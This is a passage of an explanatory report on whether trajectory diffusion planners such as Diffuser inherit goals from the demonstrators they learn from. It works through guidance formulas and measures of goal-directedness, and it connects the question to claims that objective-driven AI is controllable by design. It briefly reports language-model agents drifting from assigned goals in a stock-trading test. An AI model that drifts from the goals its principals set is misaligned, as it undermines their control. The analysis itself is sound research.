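# Do trajectory diffusion models inherit goals from the agents they were trained on?

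## How a trajectory diffusion model works, and the question about its prior

A trajectory diffusion model is a machine-learning model that generates a whole stretch of behaviour at once, such as a robot's joint positions over the next few seconds and the motor commands that produce them. It learns from recordings of agents acting. Researchers use these models as planners for robot arms, simulated walking machines and agents in mazes, and they usually add a reward or goal that steers the generated behaviour towards what they want. It is less clear what the model does without that reward or goal. Most of the recorded agents were pursuing goals, and the model may have learned to pursue them too. Or it may have learned only which states and actions tend to follow others, in which case all the direction came from the added reward or goal.

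### Recorded behaviour

A trajectory diffusion model is trained on an offline dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the standard setting, in which a learning algorithm receives a fixed set of transitions, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The algorithm must learn the best policy it can from these transitions, without trying any actions itself. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A trajectory, written τ, is a sequence of states and actions in time order: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T. For a ball in a maze, the state is where the ball is and how fast it is moving, and the action is a push.

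A demonstrator is anyone or anything whose behaviour is in the recording, skilled or not. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark built from very different demonstrators. In its two-dimensional mazes, a planner picked a random location as its goal and laid out waypoints, and a simple controller pushed a ball from one waypoint to the next. When the ball arrived, the planner picked another goal. Some of the data for walking robots come from a policy whose reinforcement learning was stopped halfway, and some from an untrained network. For a simulated hand that hammers nails and opens doors, there are 25 human demonstrations per task. D4RL is still the default benchmark, according to *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a library of 338 datasets that includes D4RL's tasks regenerated on current software. The behaviour policy is the rule for choosing actions in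 each state, averaged over all the demonstrators. According to *Learning from the Test* (2026), it can be anything from random exploration to expert demonstration.

An episode in the format of Younis and colleagues holds observations, actions, rewards, flags for how the episode ended and some optional extras. It need not include the demonstrator's goal, and the rewards don't always reveal it. In D4RL's two-dimensional mazes, the planner headed for random locations, while the test rewards reaching one fixed location. The recorded rewards therefore reflect the evaluator's goal rather than the planner's goals, which shaped the movements.

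### From noise to trajectories

Diffusion models first made their name with images. The recipe that most later work follows comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*: spoil the data with noise, and train a network to undo the damage. Take a clean example x₀, choose a noise level t, draw random Gaussian noise ε, and mix:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

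The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so at the top level almost nothing of the example survives. The network, written ε_θ, receives the spoiled example and the noise level and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training makes the squared error of that estimate as small as possible:

L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

A diffusion model generates a new sample by starting from pure noise, then repeatedly subtracting a little of the estimated noise and adding a smaller amount of fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used a thousand steps.

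By learning to estimate noise, a network also learns what the data look like. Many clean examples could have produced the same noisy array, and the network minimizes its squared error by outputting the average noise over all of them, weighted by how probable each one is. Subtracting that average moves the array towards where training examples are most concentrated. Up to sign and scale, the estimate is the gradient of the log probability density of the noisy data. Repeating this in many small steps produces a sample from roughly the distribution of the training data.

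A diffusion model trained on trajectories learns their distribution, p(τ), which is called the trajectory prior. The loss has no reward term, so a clumsy trajectory counts as much as a skillful one. A trajectory is probable under the prior because demonstrators often behaved that way.

### Diffuser

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, applied this recipe to planning. Their model, Diffuser, is old by the standards of the field, but the later designs are mostly variations on it. It lays out a trajectory as an array with one column per time step:

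```
s_0   s_1   s_2   ...   s_T
a_0   a_1   a_2   ...   a_T
```

The array has 32 columns for the walking tasks and 384 for the largest maze. Diffuser processes it much like an image, except that its convolutions run only along the time axis. Each denoising step uses only neighbouring columns to make each part of the plan consistent with the parts beside it. Over many steps, this local consistency spreads until the whole plan is consistent. Diffuser can therefore join familiar pieces in new ways. After training only on straight paths, it also produced V-shaped ones.

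The model generates all the columns at once. Janner and colleagues chose this design because, although physics can be predicted forwards in time, a sensible first step depends on where the plan is supposed to end. A model that generates a trajectory strictly in time order has no natural way to take that endpoint into account.

It helps to write out what kind of thing p(τ) is. By the ordinary rules of probability it factors into

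p(τ) = p(s₀) · ∏ π(a_t | past) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Here P is the physics of the environment, and π is how the demonstrators chose their actions given what had happened so far. The distribution Diffuser learns includes both factors, though Diffuser never computes them separately. An ordinary dynamics model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, includes only P (Janner and colleagues also tried using Diffuser this way). So if the demonstrators' goals are anywhere in the prior, they are in π.

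Planning with Diffuser means sampling from a tilted version of the prior:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) · h(τ)

The function h is large for trajectories that somebody wants. To derive it from a reward r, Janner and colleagues use a technique from control theory, treating each time step as "optimal" with a probability proportional to exp(r(s_t, a_t)). Multiplying these exponentials over the whole trajectory gives h(τ) = exp(total reward).

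Suppose 90 of 100 recorded trajectories turn left at a junction and 10 turn right, and the reward is 3 for going right and 0 for going left. Left then has a weight of 0.9 and right has a weight of 0.1 × e³, or about 2.0, so after rescaling about 69 per cent of the plans turn right. Without the reward, h equals 1 everywhere and 90 per cent of the plans turn left. A path through a wall, which no demonstrator took, has a prior probability of about zero, so a modest reward won't make it likely.

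Exact sampling from the tilted distribution is intractable, so Diffuser approximates it by nudging every denoising step. The full loop goes like this:

1. Observe the current state s and fill the array with Gaussian noise.
2. Run the network on the array. The result is a mean μ for a slightly cleaner array.
3. Shift that mean to μ + αΣ∇J(μ), where J is an estimate of the trajectory's total reward, ∇J is the direction in which that estimate rises fastest, Σ is the noise variance at this step and α sets the strength of the push.
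4. Draw the next array from a Gaussian around the shifted mean, and overwrite its first state with s.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone, which takes 20 rounds in the walking tasks and 100 in block stacking.
6. Execute the first action of the finished plan, observe where it led, and go back to step 1.

In receding-horizon execution, an agent carries out only the start of each plan before making a new one. This is slow and discards nearly all of each plan. Janner and colleagues therefore also tested a warm start, in which the planner adds some noise to the previous plan and denoises from there, so that the new plan keeps some of the old one. In the mazes, they instead ran a single plan to its end.

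### Adding an objective, and taking it away

The loop above uses reward only in step 3. The estimate J comes from a separate network, which Janner and colleagues trained on the same trajectories to predict total reward. If α is zero, step 3 has no effect, and the loop simply samples from the prior with the first state fixed.

A second method, classifier-free guidance, needs no separate reward network. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised it for images, and Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, carried it over to trajectories in a model they named Decision Diffuser. The network receives a label y along with each noisy trajectory, for instance the return (the total reward) that the trajectory earned, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At random moments in training the label gives way to a blank,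 ∅, so one network learns to denoise both with a label and without. At run time the planner asks for a return of 1 and combines the two estimates:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x, ∅) + ω · (ε_θ(x, y) − ε_θ(x, ∅))

Setting ω = 1 gives ordinary conditioning on the label, and larger values exaggerate whatever sets high-return trajectories apart. Setting ω = 0 removes the label and leaves the prior. This differs from conditioning on a low return, because the blank stands for the whole dataset, with good and bad trajectories in their original proportions.

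Papers differ on what a guidance weight of zero means. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) uses the same convention as Ajay and colleagues, in which the model ignores the condition at weight zero. Ho and Salimans write the combination as (1 + w) times the labelled estimate minus w times the blank one, so their model still follows the label at w = 0 and becomes unconditional only at w = −1. A result "without guidance" in their sense therefore does not measure the prior, because the model is still conditioned on the label.

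Decision Diffuser also differs from Diffuser in two ways that affect what remains without guidance. First, it generates only states, and a second network infers the action that leads from each state to the next. The prior still reflects the demonstrators' choices, because those choices affect which states follow which. Second, it samples at low temperature, adding less random noise per step than the sampling formula requires, which pulls samples towards the most likely trajectories. Setting ω to zero doesn't remove this pull, so sampling from the unmodified prior also requires restoring the full noise.

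Sometimes the objective is to reach a particular state rather than to maximize a reward. Janner and colleagues handle this with inpainting, a term from image editing for filling in the missing part of a picture. They write the goal state into the last column and rewrite it after every denoising step, and the model fills the columns between with a trajectory that fits both ends. In this case, h in the formula is zero for every trajectory that misses the goal. If the last column is no longer overwritten, the model fills that in too, with an ending typical of recorded trajectories that pass through the current state.

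The remaining method, selection, does not change the denoising. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) draw a batch of plans, 50 by default, fixing only the first state. A critic, which is a separate network that estimates future reward, scores the plans, and the planner acts on the best one. Lu and colleagues list this method among the guided sampling algorithms but elsewhere call it "non-guidance". Both labels have some merit. No signal guides the sampling, but the critic's objective still determines which plan is used, so the system does not run on its prior alone. If only one plan is drawn, the critic's objective has no effect.

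These methods differ, but they aim at much the same target distribution. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial mostly about images and proteins, gives this target as the pretrained distribution (the prior) multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is a constant the user sets. The target maximises expected reward minus a penalty, proportional to λ, for departing from the pretrained model. As λ grows, the reward counts for less, until only the prior is left. At any finite λ the prior is still one of the two factors, so guidance always reweights behaviour that the pretrained model could already produce.

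The current state is fixed in every case. Overwriting the first column is the same operation as writing in a goal, and Janner and colleagues point out that even reward-maximising plans need it, but it gives the model a starting point and no goal. A plan drawn this way is a sample of what demonstrators did next from that state. The state may contain evidence about what a demonstrator was doing, though nobody put it there as an instruction. A ball's velocity, for example, shows which way it was being pushed, and Decision Diffuser also fixes the few most recent states, which show more. In what follows, unguided sampling means sampling with the current state or observation fixed and no reward, return, goal or instruction. Janner and colleagues ran one of their block-stacking tasks this way to emulate the demonstrator.

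### Two claims about the prior

Janner and colleagues write, in a single sentence, that Diffuser contains information about "both environment dynamics and behaviors" and that it is "independent of reward function". Both claims are true as they mean them. The training loss has no reward term, and one prior can be used with many rewards, including ones nobody had thought of when it was trained. But the training data can still depend on reward. The half-trained walking policies in D4RL, for example, move as they do because reinforcement learning on a reward shaped them. The sentence can therefore lead to two quite different views of the prior.

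The neutrality claim is that a trajectory prior only predicts, and that all goal pursuit comes from the guidance or selection added to it. The inheritance claim is that a prior trained on goal-pursuing agents itself pursues goals when sampled without guidance.

Whether these models inherit goals matters for a familiar argument in AI safety, that a system made of a predictive model and a separate objective is a tool whose only goal is the objective it is given. LeCun (2024) promotes "Objective-Driven AI" along these lines, and in the talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* he calls for systems that plan to fulfil an objective and are controllable and safe by design. If the predictive model does inherit goals from its demonstrators, the system will still act on those goals when the objective is removed, and any new objective will have to compete with them.

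## What it means for a model to be goal-directed

People use "pursues goals" to describe quite different kinds of behaviour, and the claim that diffusion models inherit goals is easy to support on some meanings and hard on others. This report distinguishes four properties. Success above chance means reaching an outcome more often than a system acting at random would. Recovery means still reaching that outcome after being knocked off course. Persistence means keeping to one goal over time instead of switching between goals from moment to moment. Adaptation means acting differently once actions have different consequences, for instance by turning right when the right-hand corridor starts leading to where the left-hand one used to.

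A thermostat has most of these. It brings the room to the set temperature, brings it back after someone opens a window, and does so all winter. But if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so it does not adapt. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to show what adaptation requires. Psychologists make a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed behaviour. According to the summary of that literature in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), habits run automatically and respond little to the outcome's value, while goal-directed behaviour involves selecting actions by their outcomes.

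### Dennett's criterion

Most formal accounts of goal-directedness start from an idea in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). One can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, or from what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring. One can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. For example, one can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if it would then lose its rook. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really does have beliefs and desires. His later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), adds that this is true "whatever its innards".

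On this criterion, a model is goal-directed if a description such as "it is heading for the exit" predicts its trajectories better than some rival description. Diffuser can therefore qualify even though its training loss has no reward term and no part of its network stores a goal. The formal accounts differ mostly in the rival description they use.

### MEG, and a T-junction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, choose random action as the rival. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts from a utility function U, which gives each outcome a score. For every average score that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the hypothesis "this system is pursuing U" brings in as few other assumptions as possible. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

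π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | s, a])

where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the policy acts at random. As β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably, and when β is negative it prefers the worst. (For a series of decisions, a quantity that also counts later utility replaces E[U | s, a].) MEG is how well the best-fitting of these policies predicts the actual policy π, minus how well a uniform guess does:

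MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions in a trajectory, and n is the number of available actions. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. It is never negative, because β can always be set to 0. For a single choice between two actions, it is at most 1 bit.

Suppose U is 1 for going left at a T-junction and 0 for going right. If a policy always goes left, a very large β gives every turn a probability near 1. The log-probability then approaches 0, compared with −1 for a uniform guess, so the policy scores 1 bit. If the policy goes left 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting β gives left a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is 0.8 · log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 · log₂ 0.2 = −0.72, so the score is 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues get the same value, 0.19 in natural-logarithm units, for a mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent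 of the time. The 90-to-10 dataset from the previous section scores 0.53 bits, and a 50/50 policy scores 0.

Suppose that half the recorded trajectories come from a demonstrator who always goes left and half from one who always goes right. Each demonstrator alone scores 1 bit. The behaviour policy averages over the two, so it goes each way half the time and scores 0. A trajectory prior that has learned this policy perfectly also scores 0. No other utility function over the two outcomes would raise the score, because it would have to favour one side and would then predict half the turns badly.

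### Is zero a verdict on the mixture?

The zero is correct for this one choice. A model that samples from the mixture behaves here exactly like one that flips a coin, and attributing a goal to either would not help anyone predict the next turn.

The verdict at the first junction does not hold for the whole trajectory. If each corridor ends in a second junction, where the left-seeker turns left again and the right-seeker turns right again, the coin-flipper still scores 0 over both choices. The mixture scores 1 bit out of a possible 2, under a utility function that rewards the far left and far right corners equally. Its first turn is unpredictable, but after that its location shows which demonstrator it is following, so the second turn is certain. The planner that produced D4RL's maze data picked its destinations at random, so averaging its runs could hide their goals in the same way at an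 early junction, even though every run had a destination.

Even a single competent demonstrator can score zero on MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse whose every move leads into a black hole. If the mouse's goal is to reach the black hole, moving at random is also optimal. Likewise, if two corridors of equal length both lead to the exit, someone heading for the exit has no reason to prefer either. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG measures the evidence for a goal in the chosen variables, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

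The choice of utility function can matter as much as the behaviour. Suppose that each time the agent reaches the junction there is cheese in plain view, on the left or the right with equal probability. The MEG scores, in bits, are then:

| Policy | U rewards ending on the left | U rewards reaching the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | 1 | 0 |
| Turns left 80 per cent of the time | 0.28 | 0 |
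| Always turns towards the cheese | 0 | 1 |
| Turns at random | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of a left-seeker and a right-seeker | 0 | 0 |

Even the mixture can score the full bit if the state reveals which demonstrator is acting. Suppose the left-seeker always enters the junction drifting left, and the right-seeker drifting right. A utility function that depends on both drift and final position can reward ending up on the side of the drift, and so predict every turn. MacDermott and colleagues recommend the same step for agents that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness only shows fully if the utility function can refer to the instruction. An unguided model has no instruction, but the current state may indicate the goal in a similar way.

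This freedom has a price. If the utility function may refer to the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. The always-left policy is close to that case already, because "ending on the left" is barely different from "turning left", and a car with jammed steering would score 1 bit too. So would a policy that always turns right, since MEG gives a policy that reliably avoids an outcome the same score as one that reliably reaches it. (They mention a signed version that would separate the two.)

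*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency exists only relative to commitments that the observer makes beforehand, because anything with outputs can be read as pursuing something. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of doing so. Rajcic and Søgaard likewise deny that goal-directedness has an objective measure.

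This objection is less serious for trajectory priors. The inheritance claim is about the demonstrators' goals, so the utility function should come from whoever produced the data, not from a search for whatever fits the model's output. A low score on the evaluator's goal is therefore no evidence against inheritance if the demonstrators wanted something else. The objection keeps its full force where nobody recorded what the demonstrators wanted. Even a recorded goal can be too coarse. In a small gridworld, MacDermott and colleagues widened the rewarded region from one square to four and measured the optimal policy each time. Its score for the stated reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while a search over utility functions kept finding ones that scored between 32 and 35, because the policy was heading for the nearest rewarded squares throughout.

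### Reflexes and random policies as rivals

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a stiffer rival than random action, namely a reflex. Their "device" is a table that gives the next move from the last move and whatever is directly in front, with some noise. Their "agent" takes the best move towards one of four coloured balloons, with some rate of error. Each hypothesis starts at even odds, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

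P(agent | τ) = M_g(τ) / (M_g(τ) + M_d(τ))

M_g is the probability of the observed moves averaged over goals and error rates, and M_d is their probability averaged over reflex tables. A system that ran in circles or followed the walls was classified as a device. One that went straight to a balloon was classified as an agent, with odds of more than 900 to 1, and so was one that took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. When a system headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, the device hypothesis at first explained its path better. Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the agent hypothesis explained the path much better. Their account therefore tests persistence, though a rare change of goal counts only slightly against the agent hypothesis.

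The method infers a goal for each trajectory separately, so it can handle a dataset with opposite goals if the trajectories are long enough. A goal predicts behavior better than a reflex only when the goal requires different moves in different places, so the method cannot distinguish an agent from a device at a single T-junction. Under the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, any sequence of left and right turns at one junction is equally probable for both, and a thousand left turns would leave the odds at 1:1.

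Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways in which a policy might have arisen:

G(π) = P(π | optimise a random reward function) / P(π | pick a policy at random)

A value of G above 1 means that the policy is more typical of optimisation than of random choice. A stricter version uses only reward functions that are zero almost everywhere, which excludes contrived explanations of the behaviour. Since nobody can enumerate all reward functions, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to distinguish policies produced by optimisation from those chosen at random. If it gives probability p that a policy came from optimisation, then G = p/(1 − p). In random ten-state environments, the most informative feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which optimised policies rarely do.

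At the T-junction, the policy of always going left has G = 1, the neutral value, because random rewards favour each side half the time. The same policy gets the highest possible MEG score. MEG measures how well a stated goal predicts the policy, while G measures whether optimisation tends to produce policies like it, whatever the goal.

Although Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, the formal definitions of all three scores refer only to behaviour. A model that reproduces a demonstrator's policy exactly therefore gets the demonstrator's score, whatever loss it was trained with. On these accounts, the inheritance claim is true almost by definition for a prior trained on one goal-pursuing demonstrator and tested in situations that the data cover. Serious disagreement remains possible only about datasets with many demonstrators and situations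 that the demonstrators never faced. MEG is weak in such unfamiliar situations, as MacDermott and colleagues admit, because it describes behaviour only in the conditions where someone measured it.

### When consequences change

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would choose by a different rule if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is well suited to stopping the water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

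To make goal-directedness testable, Kenton and colleagues add to each variable in a causal model a second variable, its mechanism, which sets how the first depends on its causes. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. An experimenter changes that to 0.1, lets the mouse learn of the change, and watches whether its rule for choosing changes. The experimenter then repeats the test with the mouse's choice cut off from all its effects. If the rule changed in the first test but not in the second, the mouse was adapting for the sake of the consequences. A similar test shows what the mouse values for its own sake. When its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, its rule stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so the mouse valued position only as a means to cheese. They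 prove that the procedure correctly identifies the decisions and the goals behind them, under assumptions that include optimal agents and the ability to intervene freely.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but the learnt policy generally is not, which is awkward for both sides of the debate about priors. A policy from reinforcement learning is normally frozen after training. If its actions come to have different effects, it carries on as before, and only retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

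For a trajectory diffusion model, that process has to include the demonstrators. If someone swaps what lies at the ends of the two corridors, the frozen prior still turns left unless the swap is visible in the state. Retraining on the same recordings would not help, since the dataset is fixed. Only the demonstrators would have moved differently, had they known of the swap. This seems to support the neutrality claim only weakly, because the same test also disqualifies frozen policies trained only to maximise a reward. A model that detected the change in its input and responded to it could still pass.

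MacDermott and colleagues object that the choice of which variables count as mechanisms is arbitrary, so whether the same causal model contains an agent can depend on how someone draws it. Abel and colleagues raise the related difficulty that a fixed rule from states to actions is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change of rule does.

### Ability, and measures from 2025 and 2026

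A model may fail to reach an outcome because it is clumsy. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare an agent with the best it could have done with its own abilities:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best] − E[R_random])

R is the total reward, and "best" means a policy that makes full use of the agent's capabilities. At the T-junction, for an agent that can always turn left, always going left gives 1, the 80/20 policy gives 0.6, a coin flip gives 0 and always going right gives −1. Everitt and colleagues estimated language models' abilities from small tasks, such as judging a block's height from noisy measurements, and then set larger tasks that combined them. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 performed below their estimated ability on the larger tasks. In a separate test of recovery, the researchers knocked down a tower the model was building and recorded whether the model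 started again. Correcting for ability also matters for trajectory priors, because a model trained on unskilled demonstrators will miss their goals about as often as they did.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested whether models keep pursuing an assigned goal while managing a simulated stock portfolio. All of them drifted from the goal when they faced competing objectives or had spent a long time on intermediate steps. They drifted more by failing to sell unsuitable stocks than by making bad trades.

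The most recent measure comes from Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They compared the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with optimal routes through a grid, and trained probes to read the model's position and the goal's location from its internal activations. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference. The model mostly adapted to changes in the task, and when a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key. But it also showed something like a habit. With the door gone and the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

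In all three of these studies the researchers told the model what its goal was. Nobody tells an unguided prior anything, so using the same measures on one means putting the demonstrators' goals in the place of the instruction. With that substitution, the accounts test the following properties:

| Account | Property tested | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| MEG, MacDermott and colleagues | Success above chance, for a chosen utility function | Opposite goals can cancel out; recovery counts only if disturbances occur during the test |
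| Likelihood ratio, Xu and Rivera | Success above chance, for some reward function or other | Does not identify the goal; defined for deterministic policies |
| Agents and devices, Orseau and colleagues | Persistence within one trajectory | Needs a trajectory long and varied enough to rule out a reflex |
| Causal definition, Kenton and colleagues | Adaptation | Someone must change the consequences and let the system find out |
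| Capability-adjusted score, Everitt and colleagues | Success above chance, relative to ability; recovery in the fallen-tower test | Needs a separate estimate of ability |
| Stock-trading test, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* | Persistence over long tasks | Needs a goal fixed at the start |
| Grid test with probes, Arghal and colleagues | Success above chance; adaptation in the test with the useless key | Needs a known optimal route |

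## The argument that the prior is a neutral predictor

The case for the neutrality claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training uses no reward.
2. One trained prior can serve many different rewards.
3. The added function h alone determines which outcome the planner heads for.
4. Therefore the goal lies in h, and the prior has none.

People who build these models often describe the prior as separate from reward. Janner and colleagues call Diffuser independent of the reward function, and Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, call the prior "reward-agnostic". But neither group concludes that the prior is a neutral predictor. In the same paragraph where they use that term, Nuti and colleagues mention that one can also get a successful policy by simply training a diffusion model on optimal trajectories.

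### Testing the premises

Training uses no reward, but the network learns to reproduce the recorded trajectories. If everyone in the recordings was walking to the exit, an accurate model generates walks to the exit.

One prior can also serve many rewards, and the best evidence comes from mazes. Janner and colleagues ran the same trained Diffuser models with a fixed goal and with a goal that changed every episode, altering only the final state they set in the planned trajectory. Diffuser averaged 119.5 with the fixed goal and 129.4 with the changing one, on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert. IQL, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, fell from 47.0 to 16.9 when they adapted it to changing goals.

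The prior's flexibility across goals depends on the recordings it was trained on. The maze data contained routes to all parts of the maze because the destinations were random. A prior trained only on agents that turn left would also have no reward in its loss, but it would be useless for a reward on the right. Reuse across goals therefore shows that this particular prior doesn't strongly favour one destination, but not that priors in general are neutral.

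The premise that h alone determines the outcome is the one that fails. Guided planning samples from p(τ) · h(τ), and both factors affect the result. Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, make this unusually plain. They train a diffusion model on recorded trajectories and then guide it towards the actions that some other policy, the target policy, would choose. In the limit of no noise, their guided distribution has two equivalent forms:

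p_demo(τ) · ∏ π_target(a_t | s_t) = p_target(τ) · ∏ π_demo(a_t | s_t)

The left side is the demonstrators' behaviour steered by the target policy, and the right side is the same with these roles reversed. Both sides are the same distribution, so the mathematics gives no basis for calling one policy the predictor and the other the source of the goal.

Jackson and colleagues derive a correction that adds the gradient of log π_target and removes the demonstrators' influence by subtracting the gradient of log π_demo. They leave out the subtraction because they don't know the demonstrators' policy. They also think the policy's remaining influence is useful, because it keeps the generated trajectories close to the data, where the model is more reliable.

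### How a demonstrator's reward gets into log p(τ)

Under some assumptions, the demonstrators' reward appears in the same place in the formula as the reward that guidance adds. The derivation uses a framework from control theory that Diffuser also uses, described in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018).

The trajectory prior factors into the physics P and the demonstrators' choices π. Start with an agent that acts uniformly at random, so that only the physics makes some trajectories more probable than others. Treat each time step as "optimal" with probability proportional to exp(r), and keep only the trajectories in which every step is optimal. Their distribution is

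p(τ | optimal) ∝ p(s₀) · ∏ P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) · exp(total reward)

If the physics is deterministic, the product of the P terms is 1 for every physically possible trajectory and 0 for the rest. With the first state fixed, the probability of a possible trajectory is then proportional to exp(total reward).

Now suppose that the demonstrators chose their trajectories in this way, with a total reward R_D of their own. A prior that has learned their behaviour perfectly satisfies

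log p(τ) = R_D(τ) − constant

Adding guidance towards another total reward R_G, with strength λ, gives

log p̃(τ) = R_D(τ) + λ · R_G(τ) − constant

The two rewards add together. A diffusion network estimates the gradient of log p, so on nearly clean trajectories its output already points towards higher R_D, and guidance adds a push towards higher R_G. When λ is zero, the output still points towards higher R_D, so on these assumptions the goal can't lie in h alone.

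A demonstrator who picks trajectories in proportion to exp(reward) usually does well, sometimes does badly, and makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose a little. Levine shows that maximising expected reward plus the entropy (randomness) of one's actions produces this behaviour. The half-trained walking policies in D4RL needn't behave this way, and for them log p(τ) would reflect their actual behaviour, including its flaws.

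Pooling recordings from several demonstrators differs from adding guidance. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a product of distributions, which favours whatever all of them make probable, from a mixture, which includes whatever any of them makes probable. Guidance forms a product, while pooling forms a mixture. If one demonstrator heads for the north exit and another for the east exit, the product of their distributions would favour trajectories that suit both, perhaps ending somewhere between the exits. The mixture would send half the trajectories to each exit. The logarithm of a mixture is not the sum of the demonstrators' rewards, so R_D can stand for a single shared reward only if the demonstrators wanted the same thing.

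### How strong the guidance must be

The T-junction shows how the two rewards trade off. Suppose that 80 per cent of demonstrators went left, and that guidance multiplies the weight of every right-turning plan by exp(λ). The odds of turning right are then

odds(right : left) = (0.2 / 0.8) · exp(λ) = 0.25 · exp(λ)

The choice is even at λ = 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. In the terms of the derivation above, these demonstrators behave as if going left were worth 1.39 more than going right, and guidance of that strength exactly cancels their preference. The percentage of plans that turn right, for this prior and two more lopsided ones, is:

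| Guidance λ for the right arm | 80% of demonstrators went left | 99% went left | All went left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.39 | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| 5 | 97 | 60 | 0 |

The prior's preference shows when guidance is weak or points somewhere the demonstrators rarely went. At λ = 5, almost every plan from the 80 per cent prior follows the reward, so someone who ran it only at that setting could easily conclude that the prior had no preference. If the prior gives an arm zero probability, guidance of any finite strength leaves that probability at zero.

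The behaviour of trained networks is less clear-cut than the last column suggests. Diffuser can join familiar pieces into new paths, so an arm that is missing from the recordings may still have some probability under the prior. Practical guidance can push a plan into regions where the model is inaccurate, which is one reason Jackson and colleagues make the guidance strength, λ, adjustable. They trained a model on data from a partly trained running robot and guided it towards three target policies, which they had trained on random, medium and expert data. Without guidance, the model's actions were improbable under all three policies. As λ rose, the actions became steadily more probable under each. The λ needed to match actions sampled directly from the target policy differed between targets.

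### Chance and noise

The derivation assumed deterministic physics. When chance is involved, guidance no longer treats a reward as a sensible demonstrator would. Suppose the left corridor always pays 1, while the right corridor pays 5 one time in ten and −5 otherwise. Starting from a prior that turns each way equally often, guidance gives these weights:

- left: 0.5 · e¹ = 1.36
- right, with good luck: 0.5 · 0.1 · e⁵ = 7.42
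- right, with bad luck: 0.5 · 0.9 · e⁻⁵ = 0.003

About 85 per cent of the plans go right, and nearly all of those include the lucky outcome. But the planner controls only the turn, and after turning right it will lose 5 nine times out of ten. A demonstrator who weighs each corridor by its average payoff, 1 on the left and −4 on the right, would go right less than 1 per cent of the time. Levine calls the planner's behaviour risk-seeking. It arises because keeping only the successful trajectories selects for good luck as well as good choices.

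Levine corrects this by holding the physics fixed and letting only the policy change. The agent then chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q), where Q is the immediate reward plus the average value V of the states that may follow. If the demonstrators act like this, the trajectory prior becomes

log p(τ) = Σ log P + R_D(τ) + Σ (expected V − actual V) − constant

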